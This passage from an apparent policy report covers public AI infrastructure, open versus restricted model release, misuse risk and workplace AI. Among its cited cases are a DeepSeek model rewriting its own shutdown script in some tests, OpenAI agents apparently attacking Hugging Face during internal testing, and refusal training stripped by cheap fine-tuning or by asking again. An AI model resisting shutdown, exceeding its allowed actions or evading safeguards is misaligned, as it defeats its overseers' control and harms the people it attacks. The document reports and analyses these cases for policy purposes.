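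Non-discrimination can conflict with safety. Alder may have good reason to offer a model's full biological abilities only to laboratories it has checked. A non-discrimination rule would therefore need an exception for dangerous uses, which Alder could then use to refuse a competitor. A regulator could reduce this problem by making Alder publish its criteria and letting rejected customers appeal. Even so, utility rules govern only the terms on which Alder sells the models it chooses to build.

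### Computing power

A state that wants to provide an alternative can start with computing power, which is the most expensive ingredient. Davies and Vipra, who interviewed more than 20 policymakers and experts for the Ada Lovelace Institute, describe four ways to do it:

- **General supercomputers** serve climate scientists and physicists as well as AI researchers. The US Department of Energy has run such machines for decades. The risk is that the state spreads its money too thinly across different kinds of computing.
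- **Machines built for AI**, such as Britain's AI Research Resource, suit people who train large models. They can entrench dominant suppliers unless the government also does something about competition.
- **Networks of smaller centres**, such as India's Open Cloud Compute, can help new computing companies to grow. Nobody has yet shown that they work on a national scale.
- **Vouchers** let users buy time from commercial cloud companies. They need no construction, but may simply subsidise the companies that already dominate.

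Suppose the state gives Elm, the startup with a model for dentists, a $100,000 voucher, and Elm spends it with Alder. Elm gets its model, but the state has nothing left for the next applicant. A public machine could serve that applicant too, at least until its chips became outdated.

The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) mostly acts as a broker between researchers and providers of AI resources. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that its pilot connected about 900 research teams and educators with AI resources in two and a half years. The National Science Foundation, which leads the programme, counts more than 25 private-sector partners. *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure* (Kelley, 2026) names Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft among them. In September 2026 the foundation awarded $35 million over five years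 for a centre to run the programme, with a single website for users, training and technical support.

That money pays for management and coordination, not computing infrastructure, according to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*. If the programme keeps adding about 360 teams a year, the centre will cost roughly $19,000 per new team, excluding computing. This may be reasonable for researchers who need a lot of help, but they still rely on agencies and companies to keep lending machines. MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource* reports that a bipartisan group of senators reintroduced a bill in 2026 to establish the programme in law.

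The foundation's newer programme has a similar design. In August, NSF announced $100 million for regional AI hubs, and it plans to support up to ten at first. NSF pays for coordination, technical staff and teaching, while universities, states, donors and companies help provide the computers. Regions with rich universities and generous donors will find it easier to provide computers than poor regions will, which conflicts with the programme's aim of correcting uneven access.

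New York had already formed such a partnership. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed Empire AI in January 2024 with a planned budget of more than $400 million. The state would provide up to $275 million, and universities and private donors would provide the rest. Empire AI's computing centre in Buffalo serves researchers at the member institutions, which govern it jointly with their funders.

California's plan is more ambitious on paper. SB 53, the state's frontier safety law, also provides for CalCompute. The law, as published on the legal database Counsel Stack, requires "a fully owned and hosted cloud platform" with its own expert staff, inside the University of California if possible. Unions and public-interest advocates get seats on the 14-member consortium that designs it, alongside universities and technical experts. But CalCompute can't begin until the legislature funds it. The consortium's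 plan is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*. A month before the deadline, StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources to help communities keep pace* (2026) reported that the consortium was still preparing an assessment of the state's computing resources and workforce needs.

The European Union has gone further than either state with its "AI factories", supercomputing centres with support staff for startups and researchers. The EU and its member states share the cost with some private partners. By October 2025 the EU had selected 19 factories. The European Commission also wants up to five "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips, enough to train frontier models.

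Davies and Vipra compared existing programmes and found that most serve researchers. The clerk can't apply to NAIRR for help with her job search. She may benefit later from a researcher's discovery, but most science funding offers the same indirect benefit, so the argument that everyone needs AI gives little support to these particular programmes. Guha and colleagues would call this a mismatch between the instrument and the goal.

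Programmes also struggle to decide who gets time on the machines. A centre with 10,000 chips could lend all of them to one team training a large model, or lend 50 each to 200 laboratories. Sieker and colleagues complain that governments often treat more capacity as an end in itself, and recommend measuring demand before building anything. They also recommend attaching conditions to public computing time. Elm, for example, might get it free if it agreed to publish its data or its model. The conditions need to be loose enough that Elm doesn't go back to Alder, but strict enough that taxpayers aren't financing a private product.

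### Data

The state also pays to collect, clean and store data. In 2026, NSF awarded $83 million for systems that help researchers find scientific data and use it with AI. Data is cheaper to share than computing power. Giving one more team a copy of a public dataset costs almost nothing and leaves it available to everyone else, whereas two teams can't train on the same chip at the same time.

People can also build public datasets without much money. Mozilla's Common Voice collects recordings of speech, including in African languages that commercial datasets neglect. Developers can use the recordings to train speech recognition programs for those languages.

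The main difficulty is that Alder can take the data and give nothing back. Sieker and colleagues cite a complaint from the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, that automated downloads by AI companies have become a financial burden. More and more website owners also refuse to allow automated copying of their pages. The white paper proposes a "data commons", in which a trusted institution and the people who supplied the data agree on who may use it and on what terms. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, has built language datasets and AI tools to protect its community's recordings from exploitation.

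These restrictions protect the contributors but reduce openness, because outsiders who can't see the recordings can't fully check what a model learned from them. That trade-off is probably worthwhile for patients' medical records, but it isn't for old parliamentary debates.

### Models and services

Switzerland has gone beyond providing computing power and data and has built a language model. In September 2025 two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, which anyone can download and adapt. They published its weights, training methods and the means to reconstruct its training data. The larger version has 70 billion weights and was trained on about 15 trillion fragments of text in more than 1,000 languages.

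Engineers estimate training compute by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of fragments of training text, and then by six. For Apertus this gives about 6 × 10^24 operations, roughly a sixteenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold for a frontier model. The project shows that public institutions can train a sizeable model from scratch and document it far more fully than most companies do, but not that they can build one as capable as the newest models from Anthropic or OpenAI.

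Sieker and colleagues offer a scale for judging how public such a project is. They ask whether people can freely use and inspect it, whether it serves a public purpose, and whether the public controls it.

| Level | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A company shares a useful component | PyTorch, software for building models that Meta released |
| 2 | A company runs a platform that also serves public purposes | Hugging Face's site for sharing models |
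| 3 | The state funds computing power, often with private partners | The EU's AI factories |
| 4 | A publicly funded or hosted project provides data or tools | Common Voice |
| 5 | A fully open model depends on commercial computing power | OLMo, from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI |
| 6 | Data, model and computing power are all public | Alia, a Spanish public model |

The scale helps find a project's weakest part. The Allen Institute trained one version of OLMo on a European public supercomputer and another using Google's machines, so public control of the computing changed while OLMo's openness stayed the same. But a high level doesn't mean a large benefit. A level 6 model does very little if nobody runs it, while Hugging Face, at level 2, hosts more than 1.5 million models.

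Running a model for the public is a separate job from training it, and its cost grows with the number of users. If a public chatbot used a hypothetical $1 of computing per user each month, it would cost $120 million a year with 10 million users and $600 million with 50 million. A government might therefore publish a model but hesitate to offer it as a service. The French government gave the makers of BLOOM time on a national supercomputer for training, but the white paper notes that deployment remained a major hurdle for public models of this kind.

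A smaller group of users makes the problem easier. In *Why California's universities are setting up their own AI data centers*, Echelman (2026) reports that some Californian colleges are building their own data centres and alternatives to ChatGPT. The University of California and the community colleges are both discussing an expansion while continuing to work with commercial providers. A college knows roughly how many students it has, so it can plan its costs. It also has a specific reason to keep students' questions on its own machines.

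### Public budgets beside private ones

The table compares the main projects. The European figures are plans and totals that the Commission published in 2025.

| Project | Money | Capacity | Users | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR | $35 million over five years for operations | Lent by agencies and companies | American researchers, teachers and students | About 900 teams and educators served by mid-2026 |
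| CalCompute | Depends on the legislature | None yet | Not yet decided | Plan due January 2027 |
| Empire AI | Over $400 million planned at the start | A shared centre in Buffalo | Researchers at member institutions | First machine in use since late 2024 |
| Apertus | Mostly time on an existing national supercomputer | A machine with over 10,000 AI chips | Anyone can download the model | Versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters |
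| EU AI factories | About €10 billion for 2021–2027, including supercomputers | 19 selected centres | Startups, small firms and researchers | Some centres already train open models |
| EU gigafactories | €20 billion fund, plus private money | About 100,000 chips per site | Industry and researchers | Planned |

Even the largest of these sums is small by the industry's standards. According to Sieker and colleagues, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Apple spent about $218 billion on physical infrastructure in 2024. The same group with Google in place of Apple planned to spend more than three times as much in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. At that rate, these four companies would spend the equivalent of the NAIRR centre's annual budget in about five minutes, Empire AI's original budget in about five hours and the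 whole gigafactory fund in less than two weeks.

This comparison exaggerates the disadvantage, because the companies spend much of their money on machines to serve hundreds of millions of paying customers, which a university laboratory doesn't need to do. But the difference in spending does mean that no public programme in the table could replace the commercial providers.

### Cost and obsolescence

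Jeremy Nighohossian, an economist at the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, thinks governments shouldn't try to build their own AI models. His Washington Examiner article *The government has no business in AI* (2026) responds to the journalist Ezra Klein's proposal for a public option. He argues that the government would have to compete for scarce chips and engineers with the richest companies in history, and that politicians would fight over where to put the data centres. He expects a government model to be "obsolete before it was finished", and cites as evidence the disastrous launch of HealthCare.gov, the American health insurance website.

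HealthCare.gov is a fair warning about a public chatbot, which would also have to serve millions of people on its first day. It is less relevant to training a model or running a supercomputer, because the US government already operates some of the world's fastest supercomputers and public institutions built Apertus. His point about engineers is harder to answer, because a public laboratory can't match the salaries big developers pay.

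Obsolescence is the more serious problem for anyone who wants to match the frontier. Sieker and colleagues cite an estimate that the cost of the largest training runs has grown by a factor of 2.5 each year. Suppose a government pays $1 billion for a model as good as the best private one, then builds a new one each year to keep up. The next three models would cost $2.5 billion, $6.25 billion and about $15.6 billion, bringing the total to more than $25 billion. A government that spent each year what the leading companies had spent two years earlier would pay only 16% as much. Its models might be less than two years behind in ability, since later developers can learn from what others have published.

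Governments can save even more by adapting someone else's open model. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, others published more than 500 altered versions within a week. A ministry could adapt a model this way and spend its money on local languages or legal texts. But it would then depend on a company to keep publishing new models, and it often wouldn't know what data the original was trained on. Strong open models can also be misused, whether a company or a university releases them.

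### What a government model would say

Nighohossian also worries about political influence, because he expects decisions about which sources a model should use to change with the party in power. A president who disliked one newspaper could order that a public model not use it. A government that runs a chatbot might also be able to read what citizens ask it about their health, their immigration status or the government itself.

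Private models have similar problems, since their owners also choose values and sources, and officials can pressure companies. But the threat is worse if the government that runs the service can also punish people for what they type. A public chatbot therefore needs a much stronger justification than a public supercomputer, whose operators don't have to decide what is true.

One proposed protection is independence from ministers. Brandon Jackson, writing for Chatham House, suggested a British AI corporation modelled on the BBC. The BBC's editors don't take orders from the government, but ministers still negotiate its funding, so the protection is incomplete. A second protection is openness. If a public laboratory publishes its weights and training data, outsiders can look for political changes and keep running an older version. The American company Perplexity did something similar when it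 retrained DeepSeek's R1 to remove Chinese censorship. Openness helps researchers and journalists more than it helps the clerk, who will probably use whatever version the official website offers.

### Dependence on the same suppliers

Public AI is meant to reduce dependence on a few companies, but almost every project buys from them. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, made about 90% of the world's advanced logic chips in 2024, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines needed to produce them. Nvidia's chips use its own software, CUDA, which makes it expensive for customers to switch to another brand. Alia and Apertus both ran on public supercomputers that use Nvidia chips. The white paper describes its highest level as free from commercial dependencies. This is true of day-to-day control, but the supply chain still depends on commercial companies.

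Owning its machines doesn't make a public laboratory independent, but it gives the laboratory time to find another supplier. If Nvidia refuses to sell it new chips, the laboratory can keep using its old ones for several years, whereas if it rents computing from Alder and Alder closes its account, work stops that afternoon. For most countries, making their own advanced chips is close to impossible in the near future. Davies and Vipra accept that public computing can't solve the rest of the problem alone, and they also recommend measures against market concentration.

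### Does a public model have to match the frontier?

The white paper recommends that governments secure at least one permanently open "capstone" model at or near the frontier, which smaller models could build on. It also says that public bodies shouldn't race the commercial laboratories to build the largest and most capable systems. These aims are hard to reconcile if the frontier keeps moving as quickly as it has. How hard depends largely on how close to the frontier the capstone model needs to be, which in turn depends on what it is for.

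A Catalan translation service or a program that explains tax forms needs to be accurate, cheap and still available next year, but it doesn't need the best model in the world. A backup for hospitals should be good enough for the tasks that can't wait if a private service disappears, and a hospital can test this in advance. For these purposes an older or smaller model may be better, because it costs less to run.

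A public model meant to hold down private prices has to come closer to matching private models. If Alder's model finishes a lawyer's work in an hour and the public one takes a day, Alder can raise its price considerably before she switches. Free access also doesn't help the clerk much if the other applicants have paid for a far better model.

Safety researchers need the strongest systems for some of their work. A model trained with a sixteenth of the threshold amount of computing may never behave like the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so studying it could give false reassurance. A law could give researchers supervised access to the private models for a tiny fraction of what it would cost the state to build a rival.

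Ellen Zegura, who oversees computer science at the National Science Foundation, expects the agency to be "priced out" of the highest end of computing. In FedScoop's *NSF's AI agenda*, she argues that researchers should have broad access to the level below, and that they must stay "in shooting distance" of the top so that a promising idea can grow into a large project. Broad access at that level is a more realistic target than a permanent public frontier model. It still requires money every year, because a machine that is one level down in 2026 will be several levels down by 2030 if nobody replaces its chips.

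## Open release, restricted release and the risk of misuse

A company or public laboratory that has trained a strong model has to decide who may use it and in what form. Access and safety conflict most directly in this decision. If Birch publishes the weights of its hospital model, a clinic with little money can run it on its own machine and keep its patients' records in the building, but an extortionist can also run it, and Birch will never find out.

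### Forms of release

There are several options between complete secrecy and a free download.

| Form of release | Who can use the model | What the developer can monitor | What it can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Its own staff and their AI agents | Everything, if it keeps logs and reads them | The whole model |
| Vetted customers | Organisations it has approved | Each request, and which customer made it | One customer's access, or everyone's |
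| Public service | Anyone with an account | Each request, but often not who is really behind it | An account, a function or the whole model |
| Gated download | Approved organisations, on their own machines | Only what the contract makes them report | The right to use the model, but not a copy that leaks |
| Open weights | Anyone with suitable hardware | Nothing | Nothing |

Alder can move a model down this table at any time, but it can't move one back up from the last row. Even in the first row, control depends on the developer noticing what its models do. In July 2026, OpenAI took a week to realise that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face during a test it was running itself.

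Users gain much of what the developer gives up. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, writes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that people can run an open model privately, adapt it, pay only for computing, and rely on it not to change or disappear. Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses* reports that the online bank Revolut cut its coding costs by 90% after moving 2,000 engineers to Chinese open models. The June suspension cut off every customer of Anthropic's two newest models. No government could have cut off copies on the customers' own machines, so open release protects a hospital's access but also a criminal gang's.

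### The argument for restriction

The first argument for keeping the strongest models' weights private is that nobody can recall a published model (last row of the table), so a mistaken release is permanent.

Safeguards are also easy to remove. Some are filters that run on the developer's servers, so they don't come with the downloaded weights. Others come from training the model to refuse certain requests. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites an experiment that undid this training in a large version of Meta's Llama 2 for under $200 of computing. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused a hacking task, AISI's testers got past the refusal just by asking again a few times.

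Testing the public service can give a misleading picture of the downloadable model. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes an evaluation by Concordia AI in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite the script that would shut it down in 40% of tests without the provider's safeguards and 12% with them.

People have also bypassed the safeguards of closed models. Someone got around those of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its release, and Toh and Jain cite researchers who removed a closed model's protections through the customisation service its developer sold. But the developer of a closed model that learns of a bypass can block it for everyone at once and ban the people who used it, while the first successful bypass of an open-weight model keeps working permanently.

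### Howard's reply

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, argues in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) that restriction would create a worse danger. His essay responds to *Frontier AI Regulation*, which made the best-known case for licensing. He compares a general-purpose model to a computer or a pen, which nobody can make incapable of harm, so the only way to prevent misuse is to keep the full model from almost everyone and sell them a narrow service. He argues that if AI becomes extremely powerful, the few people with full access will have an enormous advantage over everyone else. Others will try to steal the weights, train their own model or gain positions of power at the companies that have one. The most powerful technology would end up with the very rich and the unscrupulous, and the rest of society would have nothing comparable to defend itself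 with.

This argument is better than a general appeal to openness because it starts from the safety advocates' own assumption about how powerful AI could become. However, some of its premises are stronger than others.

Full access matters because Alder's staff can use a model without its filters. But publishing the weights would only partly remove Alder's advantage, because someone with one suitable machine could run one copy while Alder could run a million.

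The premise about theft and rival training is weaker. A thief has good reason to keep stolen weights secret, so theft gives fewer people access to the model than publication does. Howard put the cost of training a leading model at about $100 million in 2023. If costs have grown by a factor of 2.5 each year, the estimate Sieker and colleagues cite, training one in 2026 would cost about $1.6 billion. Far fewer groups could afford that, which makes uncontrolled spread less likely but supports Howard's worry about concentration.

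Howard also claims that developing a model can't be harmful, because a model does nothing until someone uses it. He would regulate dangerous uses instead. But the attack on Hugging Face began while OpenAI was testing an unreleased model. Howard could answer that running agents with hacking tools is a use. A law about uses would then have to cover testing inside the laboratory, and so would include much of what he objected to.

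Finally, he trusts that most people are decent and will protect one another if they have equal tools. This is plausible for software, where one engineer's repair can reach millions of machines at almost no cost. It is much less plausible for a new disease, because one attacker can start an outbreak and a vaccine takes months to make.

### Marginal risk

Advocates of open release and of restricted release can both describe frightening futures, so it helps to assess a particular release by its marginal risk, which is the harm an attacker could do with it beyond what they could do without it.

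How much risk an open release adds depends on what it is compared with. Suppose 1,000 people attempt a crime. Ten would succeed with only a search engine, 14 with the open models already available, and 15 if a developer called Birch publishes its new model. AI as a whole adds five successful crimes, but Birch's release adds only one. Birch will naturally prefer the smaller number, which is the right one for judging its decision alone. But if ten developers each release a model that adds one more success, 24 people succeed, although no single release made much difference.

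In December 2026, DeepSeek adopted a policy that bases release decisions partly on how a model compares with existing ones. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), the company will rate each model separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, manipulation and loss of control. It can publish a model that is weaker than the strongest existing open model. A model that matches or beats it needs further analysis, protective measures and approval. If a model reaches the level of the best closed models, DeepSeek will publish it only with documented evidence that it stays safely below the company's "red lines". The company will also test every candidate without the safeguards of its online service.

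The red lines matter most here because they could stop a slow accumulation of risk that comparisons alone would allow. However, ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of numerical limits and doesn't promise to publish its full analyses. DeepSeek's own committee also approves the riskier releases.

Examples of misuse don't show how large the marginal risk is. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that hackers used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries. Measuring the marginal risk would require knowing how many of those attacks would have failed without the model.

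### Novices in a biology laboratory

An experiment can answer this question because it includes people who don't get the model. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless. Seventy-seven participants, chosen at random, could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The other 76 could use the internet but not AI. The people who judged the results didn't know which group each participant was in.

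Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6%). More AI users succeeded at growing cells (69% compared with 55%), and they did so about six days sooner. They also tended to get further before they failed. But both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

The headline result is only weak evidence that AI makes no difference. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but far fewer people succeeded, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When Hong and colleagues combined data from all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. The best guess is therefore a modest benefit, but AI might have made the novices slightly less likely to succeed or more than twice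 as likely.

The trial's result is still useful to a regulator, because a model's high score on a written biology test in mid-2025 evidently didn't mean that it could turn a beginner into a virologist. The participants also had an easier task than an attacker would, since they were given an equipped laboratory and didn't have to buy materials or link all the steps together. But a trained biologist may gain more from a model than a novice would, because she can recognise its mistakes, and the models of late 2026 are much stronger. The result is a reason to repeat the trial with experts and newer models before banning or approving the release of the weights of strong models on biological grounds.

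### How far open models trail closed ones

Measurements from 2026 put open models months behind closed ones. If the gap were years, governments could regulate the leading companies and leave the rest for later. AISI tested models on 70 short hacking tasks and a longer simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It then identified the earlier closed model that had performed similarly. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, compares models on an index that combines many tests. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) makes its own assessments. The CAISI lags below are based on the release dates of the models it compared.

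| Measured by | Ability | Open model | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Simulated network attack | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| CAISI | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI | General | Best open models from January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

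AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months in hacking ability for most of 2025, so the gap has narrowed on its tests. The institutions disagree about whether open models are further behind in hacking or in general ability, which suggests that differences of two or three months depend heavily on the choice of tests. A post on the forum LessWrong, *how far behind are open models*, argues that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If so, a measured lag of four months would mean an actual lag of almost eight.

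Measuring the lag in months can also understate the difference in ability, because closed models sometimes improve in jumps. In April 2026, AISI recorded some of its largest jumps in cyber ability to date, from Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step network attack on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In a separate test with 41 software flaws, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the program, while the best models did about 20 times.

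Still, Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack once in ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directed it and gave it initial access. AISI estimates that one long attempt at such an attack costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and little more than $1 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 with the comparable closed models.

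### A rule for closed models only

The White House's voluntary framework reviews certain closed models for cyber risk but reportedly leaves out open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

Suppose Alder finishes a model in January that can break into a poorly protected hospital network, and a rule makes the company add strong safeguards. If the usual lag holds, a developer the rule doesn't cover will publish an open model with the same ability between May and August. The rule would then delay misuse of this ability by four to seven months. That delay is very valuable, but only if hospitals repair their systems in the meantime.

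A review that delays Alder's release could use up some of this time. If hospitals can't use the model until a three-month review ends in April, and the open developer isn't delayed, the hospitals will have between one and four months to prepare. A government could avoid this by letting some defenders use the model during the review.

Extending the rule to open models would be difficult. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, points out that most capable open models are Chinese. Congress could forbid American websites to host them, but hackers would download copies elsewhere, and law-abiding companies would lose a cheap supplier. If Congress restricted only American developers, an even larger share of capable open models would be Chinese. Hedlin wants the United States to make safer open models a national priority. Users can easily remove a model's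 refusals, so a safer open model would have to lack the dangerous ability itself.

The lag also depends on decisions in China. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before release, and that Alibaba withheld the weights of its newest flagship Qwen model. In October China's commerce ministry proposed an export ban on AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks, with possible limits on "world-leading" language models. If these measures last, an American rule for closed models will provide more time than the 2026 figures imply. But the measures would also weaken Howard's best practical protection against concentrated power, which is companies publishing their weights. For several years, those companies had kept the leaders' advantage to months.

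### The restricted releases of 2026

American developers responded to the jump in cyber abilities by choosing who could use their models. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview out of general release and offered it to selected organisations for defensive security work. Ding and Anderson add that the company worked with the US government to let a select group test the cyber abilities of its most advanced systems. Officials played a larger part in deciding who could use the later Mythos 5. After the June suspension, the Commerce Department allowed approved organisations to return first. In September, OpenAI also decided to limit GPT-6 Astra's most powerful cyber tools to a small group of testers, Axios reported.

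Starting with a few large organisations makes sense because if the maker of a web browser finds a flaw before criminals do, its repair protects everyone who uses the browser. But those without access can be attacked too. Philip Rathle, the chief technology officer of the software company Neo4j, told Cybernews that Hugging Face defended itself with open models in July because it couldn't get access to sufficiently capable frontier ones. By his account, Hugging Face had to defend itself against a leading developer's agents with weaker tools than the attacker had. The June suspension also ended the European Union's new access to Mythos.

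Others suspect a commercial motive. In *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat*, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complains that the leaders of closed laboratories portray their open competitors as inherently risky. Guillaume Princen, Anthropic's head of international business, did say that open models carry "more risk by definition". But in July Anthropic joined the chipmaker Nvidia in opposing blanket bans on open weights, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). Nvidia sells chips to anyone who wants to run a model, so the two companies have opposite interests, and their agreement suggests that a total ban has little support in the industry.

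### Strengthening society's defences

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that most of the effort should go into resilience, which means preparing in advance so that an attack does less damage. They doubt that governments can stop powerful models from spreading, and they think trying would concentrate power and create single points of failure. They also doubt that a model can distinguish good uses from bad, since a salesman and a fraudster may ask for a persuasive email in the same words. A filter in the recipient's inbox has more information about where the message came from, so it is a better place to stop the fraud.

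The main advantage of this strategy is that it protects against attacks made with any model. A hospital that keeps offline copies of its records can recover whether the attacker used a stolen American model or a downloaded Chinese one. Open models can also help defenders. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 during the July breach. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more.

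Papadatos, a critic of open release whom The Next Web also quotes, finds this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, much faster than a hospital can. Epoch AI published an example in October that supports him. Software companies often publish a fix before it reaches their users' machines. GLM-5.3 used such fixes for the Firefox browser to identify the underlying flaws and produce working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. A published fix can therefore help attackers until users' machines receive it. Firefox could shorten that delay, but doing so is much harder for a hospital where nobody may update the old scanners without a safety check.

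Resilience against misuse is also expensive, and the people who need it often can't afford it. A developer that releases a risky model avoids having to vet users, while thousands of hospitals have to buy better security. This is an argument for making developers contribute to the cost. For biology, the obvious measures are better ventilation, faster vaccines and checks on orders for synthetic DNA. These would also help against natural diseases or careless laboratories, but they would take years.

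For cyberattacks, restriction and resilience therefore work best together, because restricting a model's release gives defenders time to build resilience. AISI treats the lag of open models behind closed ones as a short period for defenders to prepare. For biology, most of the preparation takes longer than a few months, so the case for withholding a model that a trial has shown to be dangerous is stronger than it is for cyberattacks.

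### Tiered access and the choice of users

Tiered access is meant to keep most models open and restrict only the most dangerous. Toh and Jain propose three levels. Models for learning would be as open as possible, and people could use them anonymously. Models for research and development would require registration, with stricter checks for more capable models. The most capable models would be available only to vetted organisations, through a service that records what they do and can cut off their access.

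A model's level is the highest it receives on any of four factors: what it can do, how independently it acts, the field it is for, and its purpose and safety record. A tutoring program with modest knowledge would therefore move to a higher level if it could act for long periods with control over outside accounts.

The boundaries between levels are hard to keep fixed. If the top level is defined as "near the frontier", a model moves down when a better one appears, even though it is as dangerous as before. If the level is instead set at a fixed amount of danger, more models will reach it every year, until small firms like Elm need permission for ordinary work. A fixed level is safer, but it makes the decision about who may use these models more important, because more people will depend on that decision.

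Toh and Jain would give independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, responsibility for the access levels. They also want an international standards organisation like the one that publishes the internet's technical rules. Companies follow those rules because their products wouldn't work together otherwise. A developer gains no such benefit from turning customers away, so access levels would need to be legally binding.

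Someone would still have to decide who gets top-level access. Suppose the security team of a small hospital group asks Alder for its strongest cyber tools. Checking the team costs Alder money, and the contract will bring in little. Alder might refuse for that reason, or because the group buys its AI from Birch, but cite safety. Published criteria and a written explanation for each refusal would make the real reason harder to hide. Alder shouldn't judge complaints against itself, so a public official could hear appeals and see confidential security information that Alder can't publish.

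The official would need to decide appeals quickly as well as fairly, within two or three weeks. If open models catch up in four to seven months, a hospital that wins its appeal after six months gains very little. Alder could also publish how many applicants it accepts and refuses, by country and type of organisation. It shouldn't name them, because criminals could use a list of hospitals without the tools to choose targets. The same official should check the logs of approved organisations, since an employee of a trusted bank can misuse a model too.

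None of this gives a say to the patients, who will never apply for a hacking tool but will suffer if the hospital's systems fail. The body that writes the access criteria could include them by reserving seats for patients' groups, as well as for small hospitals and local governments, as California does for unions on the CalCompute consortium.

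## Workers' say over AI in the workplace

Hospital employees can sometimes negotiate with their employer over the AI systems it uses, an option patients don't have with the companies that build them. Workers may bargain through a union, elect a council inside the company or rely on labour law. Many already work under software that does part of a manager's job. In an OECD survey cited in ITPro's *California bans firing by 'robo boss'*, 90% of American managers said they had at least one such tool, compared with 79% in Europe and 40% in Japan.

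Suppose Rowan, a company with 500 warehouse workers, wants to buy software that assigns shifts and recommends dismissals. Each week the software would predict orders and draw up the rota. Each month it would score everyone on speed and attendance, and recommend the ten lowest scorers for dismissal. The workers could have four kinds of say over the software.

| Kind of say | What Rowan has to do | What workers can do if they object | Example |
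|---|---|---|---|
| Being told | Disclose that it uses the software | Complain, sue or leave | California's SB 947 |
| Being consulted | Explain its plan in advance and hear objections | Argue, but Rowan can go ahead | EU Platform Work Directive |
| Having to agree | Get the consent of a union or council | Refuse, and force Rowan to negotiate | German works councils |
| Sharing in the gains | Pass on part of the savings | Enforce the agreement | Ro Khanna's proposals |

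Sharing in the gains is separate from agreement. Rowan could pay everyone a bonus without asking what they think of the software, or change the software to suit a union and keep all the savings.

### Being told: California's law on dismissals

On 30 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act". National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* explains that from 1 July 2027 employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If they rely "primarily" on one, a person must corroborate the result with the underlying data or other evidence, such as personnel files and witness interviews.

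Suppose the software lists one of Rowan's packers because she missed twelve shifts, but the reviewer finds that she was on protected medical leave. Rowan can't then use the result against her, as a similar example in National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* shows. If the reviewer instead confirms the result and Rowan dismisses her, Rowan must tell her in writing that it relied primarily on software and that a person checked the output. She can also ask for a description of the data about her.

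The law doesn't define "primarily relies", so Rowan might argue that it had no duty to check the score because the score was only one of several factors. Even if Rowan does check, a manager with two minutes per case and a boss who wants the list cleared may miss the medical leave, which a reviewer with an afternoon for each case would probably find. SB 947 covers only discipline and dismissal, so it doesn't restrict how the software assigns shifts.

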